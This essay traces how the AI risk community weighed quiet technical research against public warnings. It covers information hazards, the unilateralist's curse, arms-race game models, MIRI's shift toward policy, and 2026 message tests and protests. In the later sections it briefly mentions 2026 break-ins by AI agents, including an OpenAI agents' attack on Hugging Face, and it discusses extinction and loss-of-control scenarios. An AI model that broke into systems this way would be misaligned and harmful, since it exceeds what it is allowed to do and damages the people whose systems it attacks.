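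Profit explains well why companies invest, but most of the profits are still in the future. Basu cites an analysis in which the biggest data center companies have spent nearly $1 trillion more on AI since 2024 than AI has earned, and a projection that total spending on AI infrastructure will reach $10.3 trillion by 2032. Investors who spend on that scale must expect AI to become far more capable. They could have learned to expect this from the AI risk community, which was among the first to say it, or from watching the models improve.

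Companies that never accepted the warnings have also joined the race. Meta spent tens of billions of dollars to compete, even though Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist for most of this period, thought fears of extinction were absurd. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund with no known ties to the AI risk community, and its founder wants to build AGI. Both cases suggest that the race would now continue without the warnings. They are weaker evidence about how it began, because Meta and DeepSeek were partly responding to OpenAI.

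Better evidence would come from records of decisions. If Google's internal papers from 2021 and 2022 showed a firm plan to release a chatbot, OpenAI would look less important. The email of May 2015 would appear to have sped up the race considerably if the papers showed that Google had meant to wait for years. For governments, the useful records would be the drafts behind China's 2017 plan and the commission's 2024 proposal. A draft that relied on Bostrom or Aschenbrenner would support the old fear, while one that discussed only AlphaGo, chips and the other country's budget would count against it. Historians may have to wait decades for the Chinese papers, but Musk's lawsuit has already shown that a company's old emails can settle a lot.

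## How the fears shaped a quiet, research-first strategy

The Singularity Institute never tried to keep AGI out of the news. In July 2009 the Singularity Summit (2009) issued a press release for its New York conference, promising talks by researchers and a chance to meet "strategic business leaders". Its website offered press passes, banners and logos, and had a page called "Spread the Word". In its 2011 strategic plan, the institute quoted a *New York Times* op-ed by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who had written that ideas like the institute's had "tremendous currency in Silicon Valley". Lanier meant this as a criticism, but the institute was evidently pleased by the attention.

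The institute did not ask legislators to restrict AI. In its first years it had no reason to, because it wanted to build AGI as soon as possible. Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, had proposed an institution for reaching the Singularity, the point at which machines become smarter than people. In a 2024 account of its strategy, MIRI says its founders had assumed that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. It says Yudkowsky then decided this was completely wrong, and that it turned its attention to the dangers in about 2003. Its early goal does not explain why it kept avoiding politics for another twenty years after deciding that AGI might kill everyone.

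### The turn to mathematics

Until 2013, MIRI did research, taught rationality and ran the Singularity Summit. Then Singularity University acquired the Summit from MIRI, and a new nonprofit took over the teaching. After planning for dozens of hours and consulting more than twenty outsiders, MIRI (2013) announced that it would put much less effort into public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI.

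MIRI gave two reasons for cutting outreach. More of it might not achieve much, and Oxford's FHI and Cambridge's new Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) had begun to do the same work with prestige that MIRI could not match. MIRI credited the Summit with bringing its mission to thousands of people, and did not suggest that outreach had done any harm.

MIRI chose mathematics for mostly practical reasons. Yudkowsky had done more than anyone on the technical side of Friendly AI, and few people were qualified to do good research on strategy. Academics also tended to ignore strategic work because it relied on assumptions they might not share. A mathematician could quickly understand a clearly stated problem and might work on it without caring about AI risk. When MIRI posted a draft of one result, Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers commented within hours.

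The last of these reasons is close to the fear of losing scientists' respect. Professors could help prove theorems even if they would have been embarrassed to discuss the end of the world.

MIRI kept to the plan. According to its *2013 in Review*, MIRI cut outreach significantly that year, though it found some indirect kinds worthwhile. It also estimated that it had released about as much Friendly AI research in 2013 as in all previous years combined. MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) called for further cuts, leaving most outreach to FHI, CSER, the Future of Life Institute, Stuart Russell and others such as James Barrat, a filmmaker who had just published a popular book subtitled *Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era*. MIRI's willingness to leave outreach to Barrat suggests that fear of alarming the public was not its main reason for cutting back.

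In October 2013 Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser defended the strategy to three skeptical visitors: Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, and Dario Amodei, then a biophysicist there. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) is an edited transcript. Yudkowsky said that civilization was not dealing with the problem and that he did not expect this to change, so MIRI's mission was "just go do it". He had never had much hope of making a careless AGI project's AI safe by bringing it research results at the last minute. He wanted to gather people to do research more than people to influence others.

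Steinhardt made a good objection. He thought that the more technical work safety researchers did, the later developers could add safety to a system. Building it in from the start would require the least technical work, but much more outreach to persuade developers in time. Yudkowsky believed that safety had to be built in from the start, so by this reasoning outreach mattered more. He expected, however, that the AI would have to come from a project far more worried than any that then existed, whether or not it was MIRI.

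MIRI's summary of the meeting (2014) lists twelve disagreements, none of them about whether warning people would do harm. Karnofsky and Amodei thought it relatively easy to get people to rally behind safety, while Yudkowsky thought it hard. Amodei did mention hearing Yudkowsky say that efforts to make science more honest might be bad, because they could speed up AI more than they sped up work on Friendly AI. Yudkowsky's worry in this case was that better science, rather than public alarm, would hasten AGI.

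### Researchers before the public

MIRI most wanted to reach people who might do technical work. When a LessWrong user proposed a short document for the public in 2013, another replied that pamphlets would not work, because the argument was too far from anything most readers already believed. A third asked whether the second had not been convinced by a short paragraph by I. J. Good. That was a fair question, but people who read Good were probably already unusual. Another argument for starting with researchers was that technical results bring prestige, and people listen to those who have it.

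The clearest example of this approach is the Future of Life Institute's conference in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to *Slides online from The Future of AI*, the organizers did not make it public until it was over. They also kept journalists out and promised not to share anyone's statements without permission, so that people could speak candidly, according to *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). An AI professor could admit to being worried without a newspaper printing the remark beside a picture of the Terminator.

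The scientific organizers included all three founders of DeepMind, along with Horvitz and Selman, who had led the skeptical AAAI panel six years earlier. At a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk gave talks, and Yudkowsky joined the panel. The organizers also gave a morning to law, but mostly to liability and the ethics of autonomous systems. They pointed out that if self-driving cars halved the 32,000 annual traffic deaths in the United States, carmakers would get 16,000 lawsuits instead of 16,000 thank-you notes. The program asked how legislation could "best protect the AI industry and consumers", which is a long way from asking how to restrict AGI. (Bill Hibbard, who had urged Yudkowsky to support regulation in 2003, was there too.)

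The open letter from the conference called for research. By 11 January more than 70 people had signed, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The Future of Life Institute's *2015 A Year in Review* says that essentially all of the roughly 80 participants had signed by the end, and that few AI researchers had been thinking about safety beforehand. The institute was judging its own event, but funding did follow that summer, when it chose 37 research teams to receive $7 million from Musk and Open Philanthropy. Musk and Ilya Sutskever, who had both been in Puerto Rico, helped to found OpenAI later that year.

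The Future of Life Institute's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015) announced the grants alongside a second open letter, signed by thousands of people, calling for a worldwide ban on offensive autonomous weapons. The institute campaigned publicly for this ban in the same year that it held a private meeting about AGI, so it had no general objection to campaigning. A weapons ban had precedents in international law and a fairly clear target, whereas in 2015 nobody had drafted a workable rule for AGI.

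### Information hazards

People who wanted to hold back found two useful ideas in Bostrom's work. One was the information hazard, which is the risk from spreading true information. It also appears in the 2013 model of the race. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) gives a blueprint for a hydrogen bomb as an obvious example. A less obvious example is the attention hazard, where the idea is already public and the harm comes from drawing attention to it. Someone who wants to hurt people has countless ways to try and does not know which would work best. If experts spend all their time discussing viruses, that person learns that viruses are worth a closer look.

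The idea applies easily to AGI. A general in 2011 could have seen superhuman machines in many films, as Tomasik would point out, but he also had drones, lasers and cyberweapons to think about. If respected professors told him that AGI mattered more than all of these, they would be helping him choose which technology to pursue.

Bostrom catalogued the ways information can do harm without weighing them against its benefits, and he did not conclude that people should keep quiet. He also warned that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may decide the idea is valuable. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former intelligence officer, became a bestseller when Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

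His catalogue also covers the fear of losing scientists' respect, which he calls signaling hazard. Some subjects attract crackpots, so serious academics avoid them and important research doesn't get done. Academics who do take up such a subject may protect their reputations with less effective methods that crackpots find hard to copy, such as excessive formalism. MIRI turned to mathematics two years later because it thought the mathematics was necessary for a safe AI, but academic respectability was also one of the attractions.

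The concept of an information hazard came too late to explain the choices of the early 2000s. The 2009 draft of Bostrom's *Information Hazards* already includes the definition, but by then the institute had existed for nine years. Even without the concept, the institute had withheld technical work from 2005 to 2007 because it feared speeding up AGI.

### The unilateralist's curse

The other idea is the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that several groups know about a danger and any one of them can make it public. They all want what is best for everybody, but they disagree about whether going public would help. If each acts on its own judgment, the group most optimistic about going public decides for all of them. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, named this problem after the winner's curse in auctions. As Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's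 Curse*, the winning bidder may have paid too much, because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

In their model, an action has a true value that nobody knows. Each group's estimate is the true value plus a random error, and a group acts if its estimate is above zero. If each group has a probability *p* of wrongly seeing a benefit, the chance that at least one of *N* groups acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

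Suppose going public would do harm, with a true value of −1, and groups' errors in estimating that value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A group wrongly goes public only if it overestimates the value by more than 1, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that four groups all stay silent is 0.84⁴, or about 50%.

| Groups able to go public | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
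| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |

No group in this example is selfish or biased toward speaking, and each is right 84% of the time. But with ten groups, at least one will probably make the harmful announcement.

Bostrom and his coauthors proposed a "principle of conformity", under which each group should become less willing to act alone. Groups can do this by sharing evidence and talking, or by holding a vote and respecting the result. With five groups in the example above, the chance of a mistake is 58% if each acts alone but 3% if they need a majority. Groups that can't communicate can demand a larger expected benefit before acting. When values near zero are the most common and good actions are as likely as bad ones, Bostrom and his coauthors calculate that each of four groups should act only if its estimate is above 1. That would reduce the chance of the harmful announcement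 from 50% to 9%. If going public were a good idea, with a value of +1, at least one group would still do it 94% of the time.

These numbers strongly support consulting others before publicizing something dangerous, but they are weaker support for staying silent about AI. In the model, the groups make errors independently, whereas many of the people who worried about AI had read the same few writers and belonged to the same forum. If they all mistakenly believed that the public would panic, a vote among them would not correct the mistake.

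Bostrom and colleagues acknowledged that history seems to be full of people who were right to act alone, and that it was "embarrassing" for their argument to appear to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. They suggested that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons, in which case the unilateralist's curse usefully offset that deference. A later essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, gives this concession more weight. The concession matters for AI because people who fear ridicule are already reluctant to speak, and a rule against acting alone would make them more reluctant.

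The other problem is who should have a vote. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, in 1971. Most of the officials who could have leaked them presumably thought doing so was wrong, so a vote among those officials would have stopped him, but a vote that included the public might not have. AI risk is similar because it threatens everybody, but only a few people were deciding whether to publicize it.

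The same reasoning applies to building AGI. If ten companies each judge, with some error, whether their machine is safe to switch on, the most optimistic one decides for everyone. That seems more dangerous than unwise publicity. Bostrom and colleagues observe that laws often protect people from the unilateralist's curse by taking such decisions away from individuals. Someone who accepts the argument therefore has a reason to want AI companies regulated as well as to be careful about publicity.

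The argument about the unilateralist's curse cannot have been an early motive, because it came too late. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* was a working paper in 2013, and a journal published the final version in 2016. Bill Joy had gone public in 2000 without first seeking others' agreement.

### A proposal to mislead the public

A few people wanted to go much further than keeping quiet. In 2011 a German LessWrong user with a background in psychology posted an essay, *Self-improving AGI*, asking whether a "confrontational or a secretive approach" would work better. The user thought it harmless to talk about AGI while outsiders considered it science fiction, but expected people to start believing in it as robots became common. They might then try to stop it, perhaps violently. The user wanted scientists from many countries to develop AGI together, somewhat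 like the physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The scientists would say that they were building a machine about as clever as a person, without mentioning that it might make itself vastly cleverer.

The argument started from a choice between requiring the world's population to consent to AGI and letting experts decide without that consent. The user thought the public would "never consent", however honestly anyone made the case, noting that about 40% of Americans were creationists and that most people were not going to become rational within thirty years. If the experts were going to proceed anyway, the only remaining question about public opinion was how to manage it.

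The most thorough reply made three objections:

1. Programmers make mistakes, and they catch more of them when more people can read the code. For this reason cryptographers distrust any system whose design is secret.
2. A secret team that discovers that some approach is dangerous can't easily warn other teams. Three teams might each find one flaw and miss the other two.
3. If people got even an inkling that a project had lied to them, they would stop believing anything it said about safety. The essay had already made its writer a liability to any future project.

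The essay's writer accepted the first two and added that if anyone leaked the truth, the public backlash would be "absolutely fatal". This concession means that the plan to avoid a backlash could produce a much worse one. Another user answered the point about code by saying that cryptographers get to fix their early mistakes, whereas somebody who copied and ran an unfinished AGI might not get a second chance. That is a reason to keep the code private, but developers can do so without lying about what they are building.

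Other commenters did not share the goal. One asked whether it wouldn't be better for the public to know about AGI and forbid it than for some obscure group to botch it. Another thought "the anti-AI crazies are on our side", because their pressure would slow careless developers. The essay's writer, like Max More in 2000, feared a delay that these commenters would have welcomed.

The essay's score stayed just above zero, and its writer complained about this in a later addition. The score is a poor measure of what readers thought of secrecy, since one commenter blamed the plain style for the low score and another thought the post too undeveloped for the front page. The comments are better evidence, and most that took the proposal seriously opposed it. Even the writer thought public outreach was fine for the time being and that the community should reconsider in about ten years.

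### Why they chose research

Even if public campaigns had been harmless, people at the institute would still have had several reasons to do research. Yudkowsky, for example, preferred local strategies because he expected a sudden takeoff and thought a halt impossible. In 2010 he and colleagues wrote that the takeoff might be too fast for researchers and policymakers to develop adequate safeguards.

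They also hoped that a friendly superintelligence would cure diseases and reduce the risk of nuclear war, so they saw a permanent ban as a different kind of catastrophe. MIRI still says it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built such a superintelligence.

The institute also described itself in 2010 as "too small to carry out all the needed research" and hoped to start programs that others would continue. Its size explains why it didn't run a national campaign, but it could still have hired a lobbyist instead of mathematicians.

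Personal taste may have contributed to the research-first strategy, though this is hard to document because people don't usually state such preferences in strategic plans. MIRI attracted people who enjoyed mathematics and disliked politics, and it came to depend on their skills. When it announced in 2024 that it would put policy and communication ahead of research, one reader wondered whether a staff recruited largely for technical knowledge could manage the change.

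Yudkowsky published several of these fears in 2001, and LessWrong users discussed nearly all of them. But they are missing from the plans of 2013 and 2014, where MIRI explained its strategy in most detail. MIRI's leaders might have kept such worries out of public documents, and the participants in the 2013 conversation edited the transcript partly for privacy. But Yudkowsky had been stating his objections to politics in print for years, so he had little reason to start hiding them.

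Later recollections need more care. MIRI wrote in 2024 that its past outreach had been mostly to technical audiences. In 2013 it had called public outreach a major focus of its work, so the later description fits the years after the Summit better than the years before. The 2024 account says that MIRI had put its hopes in technical work because an international agreement would be difficult. It doesn't mention a backlash, but it says the public responded to warnings in 2023 more reasonably than MIRI had expected, which suggests that low expectations of the public had played some part. The fears are more prominent in Grace's 2022 list, but that is weak evidence about the early years.

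On this evidence, the fears better explain how these people spoke than why they chose research. Fear of losing scientists' respect probably shaped the press rules in Puerto Rico and the mild wording of the letter, and it was one reason mathematics appealed to them. Fear of hastening AGI led the institute to withhold some results. But someone who expected a sudden takeoff and thought a halt impossible would have chosen research in 2005 even if campaigning had been safe.

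There seems to be no record of the institute lobbying officials privately in its early years, which also suggests that fear of public alarm does not fully explain its quiet strategy. Someone who feared alarm but believed in a treaty could have talked to officials in private, as arms control experts often do. Fear of a race might explain why the institute didn't, since a private warning can tempt a government into one as easily as a public warning can. But Shulman had written openly about AI arms control in 2009, and a year later the institute publicly listed international cooperation among the subjects it wanted people to study, so it does not seem to have been very frightened of raising the subject.

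MIRI's later change of course is further evidence. In 2023 it began to seek an international halt because, it said, it had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and its attempts to reach the public were going better than expected. The danger of a race remained, but MIRI had changed its estimate of which strategy might work.

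## The case for speaking to the public, and those who still object

The argument among people worried about AI began before MIRI changed course in 2023. Readers kept asking Scott Alexander why the AI safety movement didn't treat AI companies the way environmentalists treat oil companies. He answered in August 2022 in *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. That December, Katja Grace published her essay on slowing down AI, which challenged his reasons and many others.

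### Staying on good terms with AI companies

Two of the biggest AI safety teams worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and people who feared AI had helped to found or fund the leading AI companies. Alexander admitted that this was odd. He asked readers to imagine Greenpeace and Exxon going to the same parties as two halves of a "fossil fuel community".

He still thought hostility toward AI companies would be a mistake. A campaign to shame them would do the most damage to those that could be shamed, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, companies that cared less about safety would take the lead. He asked whether people would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. He had made up the dates, and he conceded that a thirty-year delay might be worth it no matter who got there first.

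The alliance also had practical benefits. The companies paid for safety teams, gave them access to the newest models, and were listening to a proposal for a common policy on publishing dangerous results. Most AI researchers elsewhere were neutral or friendly toward safety work. If the movement attacked their field, these researchers might come to see safety advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. Alexander called the case for turning against the companies "pretty slim".

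He was more open to regulation than to shaming. He would even have accepted a law that let only three big companies research AGI, provided they did it slowly. The obstacle was that an agreement with China sounded very hard to get. When he said so to people who worked on AI policy, they asked whether it was harder than making superintelligent AI safe, and he conceded the point.

### Grace's answers

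Grace's main complaint was the question Alexander couldn't answer. She objected that people had spent fifteen years trying to design a godlike machine of perfect goodness, and when that proved hard, they dismissed the idea of stopping dangerous AI because it would mean coordinating a lot of people. If they had been as easily discouraged about technical work, she wrote, Yudkowsky would have noticed the obstacles in 2005 and given up.

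Yudkowsky argued in his 2008 chapter that restraining a technology takes a majority, whereas a few people can solve a technical problem. Grace thought this exaggerated how much agreement restraint needs. She pointed out that almost everyone avoids eating sand without a treaty, because hardly anyone wants to eat it. If AGI would probably kill the people who build it, she argued, accurate information might produce much of the needed restraint. She guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories would be enough for a decent delay.

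She also denied that restraint was unusual. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Few countries have pursued human cloning. These examples refute the idea that people always build whatever is valuable. But they are weaker evidence about governments that expect AGI to let one country disarm another, because a vaccine can't do that.

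Grace replied to the worry about ignorant regulators that people don't need to understand something well to slow it down, and that badly informed rules slow things down every day, usually by accident. Yudkowsky had feared such rules in 2001 because he wanted a particular kind of AI to succeed, but they are a much smaller problem for someone who mainly wants more time.

Grace was most irritated by the claim that asking for slower progress meant "defecting" against friends in AI research. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, had predicted that AI researchers would come to see the safety community as "their enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever." Grace answered that researchers don't want to destroy the world either, and that many of them think AI might. If people were worried that companies would retaliate, they should say that rather than describe caution as a betrayal. This is fair,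 but retaliation would do just as much harm whatever people called it. Her better point was that the safety community didn't have to run the campaign, since plenty of other people had a stake in the outcome and no friendships to lose.

### When racing makes sense

Grace used a simple game to challenge the fear of a race. Two countries each decide whether to build AI. Building uses up 1 unit, and a country that builds alone takes the other's 10 units. She then added a chance that building AI destroys everything, in which case both countries lose 10 units, whoever built it. The expected results depend on how likely that destruction is.

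| Chance that building destroys everything | Neither builds | Only one builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 each | 9 for the builder, −10 for the other | −1 each |
| 50% | 0 each | −1 for the builder, −10 for the other | −6 each |
| 100% | 0 each | −11 for the builder, −10 for the other | −11 each |

If there is no risk of destruction, a country does better by building AGI whether or not its rival does, which is the usual idea of an arms race. If destruction is certain, it should never build. With these payoffs, a country should match its rival's choice when the risk is between 45% and 90%, so two countries that trust each other can both hold back, while two that don't will both build.

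Grace said that she had invented the numbers in her game, and the results depend heavily on one of them, which makes extinction no worse than losing to the rival. If extinction is instead ten times worse, a country should hold back once the risk passes about 8%, as long as its rival holds back too. If the rival is going to build anyway, building remains the better choice until the risk reaches 90%, because the rival is already exposing everyone to the danger. This assumes that a second builder adds no further danger. In the 2013 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, no team could decide to stay out. Once countries have that option, a warning that both sides believe can end a race, provided each can check on the other.

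In a more complicated model, Grace found a case where it was best to ignore a reckless rival and put everything into safety, even though this cut the chance of finishing first from 50% to zero. The rival could use half of the safety work, and that did more good than winning would have. Grace thought her models probably weren't very good, but they do show that the answer isn't obvious, which is all she wanted them to show.

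### Yudkowsky goes to *TIME*

Grace had explained AI risk to taxi drivers, a makeup artist and her therapist without much trouble. She suspected that the most stubborn skeptics were intellectuals in circles close to the AI risk community. Her evidence was anecdotal, but Yudkowsky reported similar anecdotes within a few months.

On 29 March 2023, TIME published Yudkowsky's article calling for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large AI training runs. An open letter that day asked for a six-month pause, but he refused to sign it because it asked for too little. Friends had told him that when people outside the industry first hear about the risk of extinction, they say "maybe we should not build AGI, then." He thought this response was saner than anything he had heard in twenty years of trying to get the industry to take the danger seriously.

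He still didn't expect governments to adopt the ban he proposed. In a note he added two days later, he wrote that he had spent those twenty years looking for other options because "I don't expect we actually have that resort". His view that political strategies usually fail hadn't changed, but he had lost hope in the alternative.

Yudkowsky's article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* divided people who shared his fears. In the LessWrong comments, one user wrote that many organizations had made an "explicit decision to not do public outreach" and that the world had been deceived as a result. Another pointed out that the subject had not been much of a secret. Barack Obama had discussed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with *WIRED* in 2016, and his administration had cited papers by MIRI and FHI. Commenters spent much of the thread arguing over whether it was a "call for violence" to say that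 countries should be willing to bomb a rogue data center.

On the Effective Altruism Forum's page for *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a reader worried that the article would make the field less credible to people who cared about safety but still wanted to use AI to improve the world. Another reader tested this by sending the article to four friends who didn't work on AI, which was too small a sample to prove much but more evidence than most people in the argument had collected. One friend couldn't see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but took the experts' word that it might and favored slowing down drastically. Another friend wanted safeguards but found the article overwrought.

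The response to the *TIME* article helped persuade MIRI to address the public. It was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Later that year MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, attended a Senate forum on AI where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, began by asking everyone for their probability of doom. The latest models had also impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they expected, so they thought there was less time left. Lisa Thiergart of MIRI dissented from the new plan in a footnote. She thought MIRI was better at research, and that strong technical arguments aimed at scientific advisers and laboratory leaders would achieve more than philosophical ones aimed at the public.

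### Refusing to soften the message

People advised MIRI's new communications team to be diplomatic and save up its credibility. MIRI rejected the advice in May 2024. It said that other groups were already taking the pragmatic approach, and that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but said something weaker in public. It also thought audiences could tell when somebody was managing them. MIRI wanted governments to shut down the development of the most advanced AI everywhere, and thought they would do so only if they understood that the alternative was death. One of its writers said in *Communications in Hard Mode* that "Respectability may be overrated, but credibility is not". MIRI left protests to others because it didn't think it was good at them.

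In September 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book's online supplement, Soares's *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* responds to people who would rather talk about job losses, bioterrorism or the water that data centers use than extinction. He and Yudkowsky think this is dishonest and that listeners notice, because arguments about something the speaker considers secondary tend to come out slightly wrong. They also think it is unnecessary, since officials respond well to plain talk about superintelligence. They add that a law against deepfakes would not stop a company from building superintelligence, and that there may not be time to lead people gradually from familiar problems to the risk of extinction.

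The point about deepfakes is hard to answer, at least for anyone who wants a halt. The charge of dishonesty applies only to people who hide what they are really afraid of, since someone can campaign honestly about both jobs and extinction.

Soares supports the claim about officials with his own experience. At one dinner, people "concerned about AI" brought up terrorists who might use it. An elected official replied that he was much more worried about an AI that improved itself and wiped everyone out, possibly within three years. Soares also lists praise for the book from former officials, including Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve, and Fiona Hill, who worked on the National Security Council. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's AI center, was skeptical that AI would cause extinction but thought the proposals deserved serious consideration. These examples are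 evidence that such officials exist, which people in 2005 might well have doubted. They don't show how common such officials are, because publishers choose favorable reviews for the cover and an official who accepts an invitation to discuss AI is probably more open-minded than most.

Better evidence comes from Britain, where the campaign group ControlAI tells legislators directly about extinction risk and asks them to publicly support binding rules. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez says she met more than 70 parliamentarians from several parties between late 2024 and May 2025. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the group's team of three persuaded over a hundred parliamentarians to publicly back AI safety measures.

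Supporters took this as proof that other organizations had been timid. *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, a 2026 essay promoting ControlAI's plan, complains that people appear to agree and then propose raising awareness without mentioning extinction, because that is easier. A critic replied in the essay's comments that briefings and signatures are not results, and asked how many of these politicians had made the danger one of their main issues. The critic is right that signing a statement demands little of a politician. Still, a hundred politicians were willing to sign this one, despite the earlier fear that they would laugh.

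### What a mass movement might lose

Talking to legislators one at a time is still a fairly quiet strategy. Whether to build a mass movement is a harder question. The policy writer Anton Leicht argued against building one in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, two weeks before the book came out.

Leicht thinks the arguments about losing control of AI are too complicated to attract a crowd. A movement would therefore have to recruit people who are angry about jobs, the environment or technology companies, and they would end up deciding its demands. Safety experts also need to change their proposals as the technology changes. A movement formed to demand a pause at the level of GPT-4 would by now be asking for something unworkable, and its members would see any change to that demand as a betrayal. Road safety campaigners can move from seatbelts to speed limits because everyone can see whether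 fewer people are dying, but nobody can see whether the risk of extinction is falling.

Leicht also thinks a movement would weaken both the field's public support, which politicians believe is genuine, and the credibility of its experts. He thinks this support helped persuade 99 senators to reject the ban on state AI laws in July 2025, and that it would have mattered less if opponents could have traced the phone calls to senators back to a few rich donors. Research on protest suggests that radicals can help moderates as long as the public can tell them apart. In AI safety the two groups often share funders, so Leicht expects every blunder by a protester to count against the researchers. He would prefer narrow groups with a real constituency, such as artists worried about copyright, and cites as a model Encode, a youth organization that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material.

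Some later events fit his account. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described an event in Berkeley where safety groups coached people who normally made videos about romance novels or tech tips on how to warn their followers about rogue AI. Opponents could easily cite this as a sign that the concern was manufactured. When AI became an election issue in 2026, data centers got most of the attention.

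Alex McCoy, who builds left-wing alliances for the advocacy group Humans First, calls Leicht's view "emblematic of the sort of anti-politics" found in AI safety. He told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that the organized groups that turn up will shape what it does. Transformer adds that years of working behind the scenes left a gap that industry lobbyists and populist politicians filled. The anger over data centers supports McCoy's argument at least as well as Leicht's, because the movement against them grew without much help from AI safety groups. If popular causes are going to dominate AI politics anyway, staying out of them protects the field's reputation but gives it no say.

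Staying quiet had also damaged the AI safety movement's reputation. In 2024, *Big Picture AI Safety* asked experts what mistakes the movement had made. There was no consensus, but a common answer was that it had relied too much on theoretical arguments. Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, thought it had put too much effort into fundraising and back-room deals. He said an outsider can't easily tell such behavior from a deliberate attempt to gain power.

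McCoy and Soares both want to speak publicly, but they disagree about what to say. McCoy thinks rich men in San Francisco talking about extinction will never bring hundreds of people to a protest, but that issues like jobs, surveillance and children will. John Sherman, now a full-time campaigner, similarly talks of taking "side roads" to the subject of extinction, but Soares thinks there is no time for that.

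### What audiences respond to

The protests of 2026 offer some support for McCoy's view. In March, Soares spoke at Stop the AI Race, a march that went to Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Transformer estimated the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. The marchers wanted chief executives to promise to pause if every other company did too. Amodei called for a slowdown six months later, but the summer's break-ins by AI agents are a much more likely reason than the march.

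Tests of messages on the general public mostly favor McCoy as well. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,063 people in which warnings about jobs and children mobilized people most, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites surveys in five countries in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, while campaigners were talking more about extinction. The campaigners may not have caused the fall, since people were also getting used to chatbots in those years. Quinnipiac's poll after the 2026 break-ins also found most Americans concerned about human survival.

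Disbelief doesn't seem to be the main problem. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters, in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction ranked at least two other issues above AI. People who worried about AI early on had expected the public to either scoff or panic, and hardly anyone seems to have predicted that people would agree and carry on as before.

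Longer exposure can change minds, at least in the short term. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which Soares co-wrote, surveyed 89 people before and after a discussion of his book at Harvard. Their median estimate of the risk from unrestrained AI development rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The audience had chosen to come and was already far more worried than the public, and there was no later survey to test whether the effect lasted.

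The most useful finding for campaigners may be an order of topics that worked with every group in one study. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious played messages to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the successful story began with present problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, moved on to the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, and finished with catastrophe. A volunteer who canvassed voters describes a similar experience in *Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk*, and suggests that for people already thinking about mass unemployment, it isn't a large step to consider losing control of AI.

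A speaker who tells the whole story in that order hides nothing, so Soares's objection about honesty doesn't apply. Leicht's objection still does, because a dial test can show that people stayed interested until the end but can't predict what they will still be demanding two years later, after Congress has responded with a law on children's chatbots.

### The fears people kept

Evidence has led people in the field to mostly drop the fear that the public would find AI risk absurd. MIRI said in 2024 that it had been surprised. The fear that amateurs would lose scientists' respect weakened once Hinton and Bengio were giving the warning themselves, but a version of it survives in Leicht's worry about policy experts' standing with officials.

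He also still warns about bad laws. He expects vague popular demand to produce rules that satisfy people who "want AI regulation" without making anyone much safer. He expects jobs and similar issues to turn AI into a partisan fight, and would rather the safety movement didn't add to it.

Nobody refuted the fear of a race. Grace showed that racing is often a poor choice for a country that understands the danger, but that argument doesn't cover countries that don't. In its two 2024 statements, MIRI explained at length why outreach might succeed but didn't discuss whether it might make governments hurry. MIRI had come to expect that humanity would lose control of AI unless governments stepped in, so from its perspective a warning that sped up the race by a few years would do less harm. Alexander and Leicht put more value on the careful companies and expert negotiations that a loud campaign might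 damage. In *TIME*, Yudkowsky addressed the danger by telling governments to "frame nothing as a conflict between national interests" and saying that China would have to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage.
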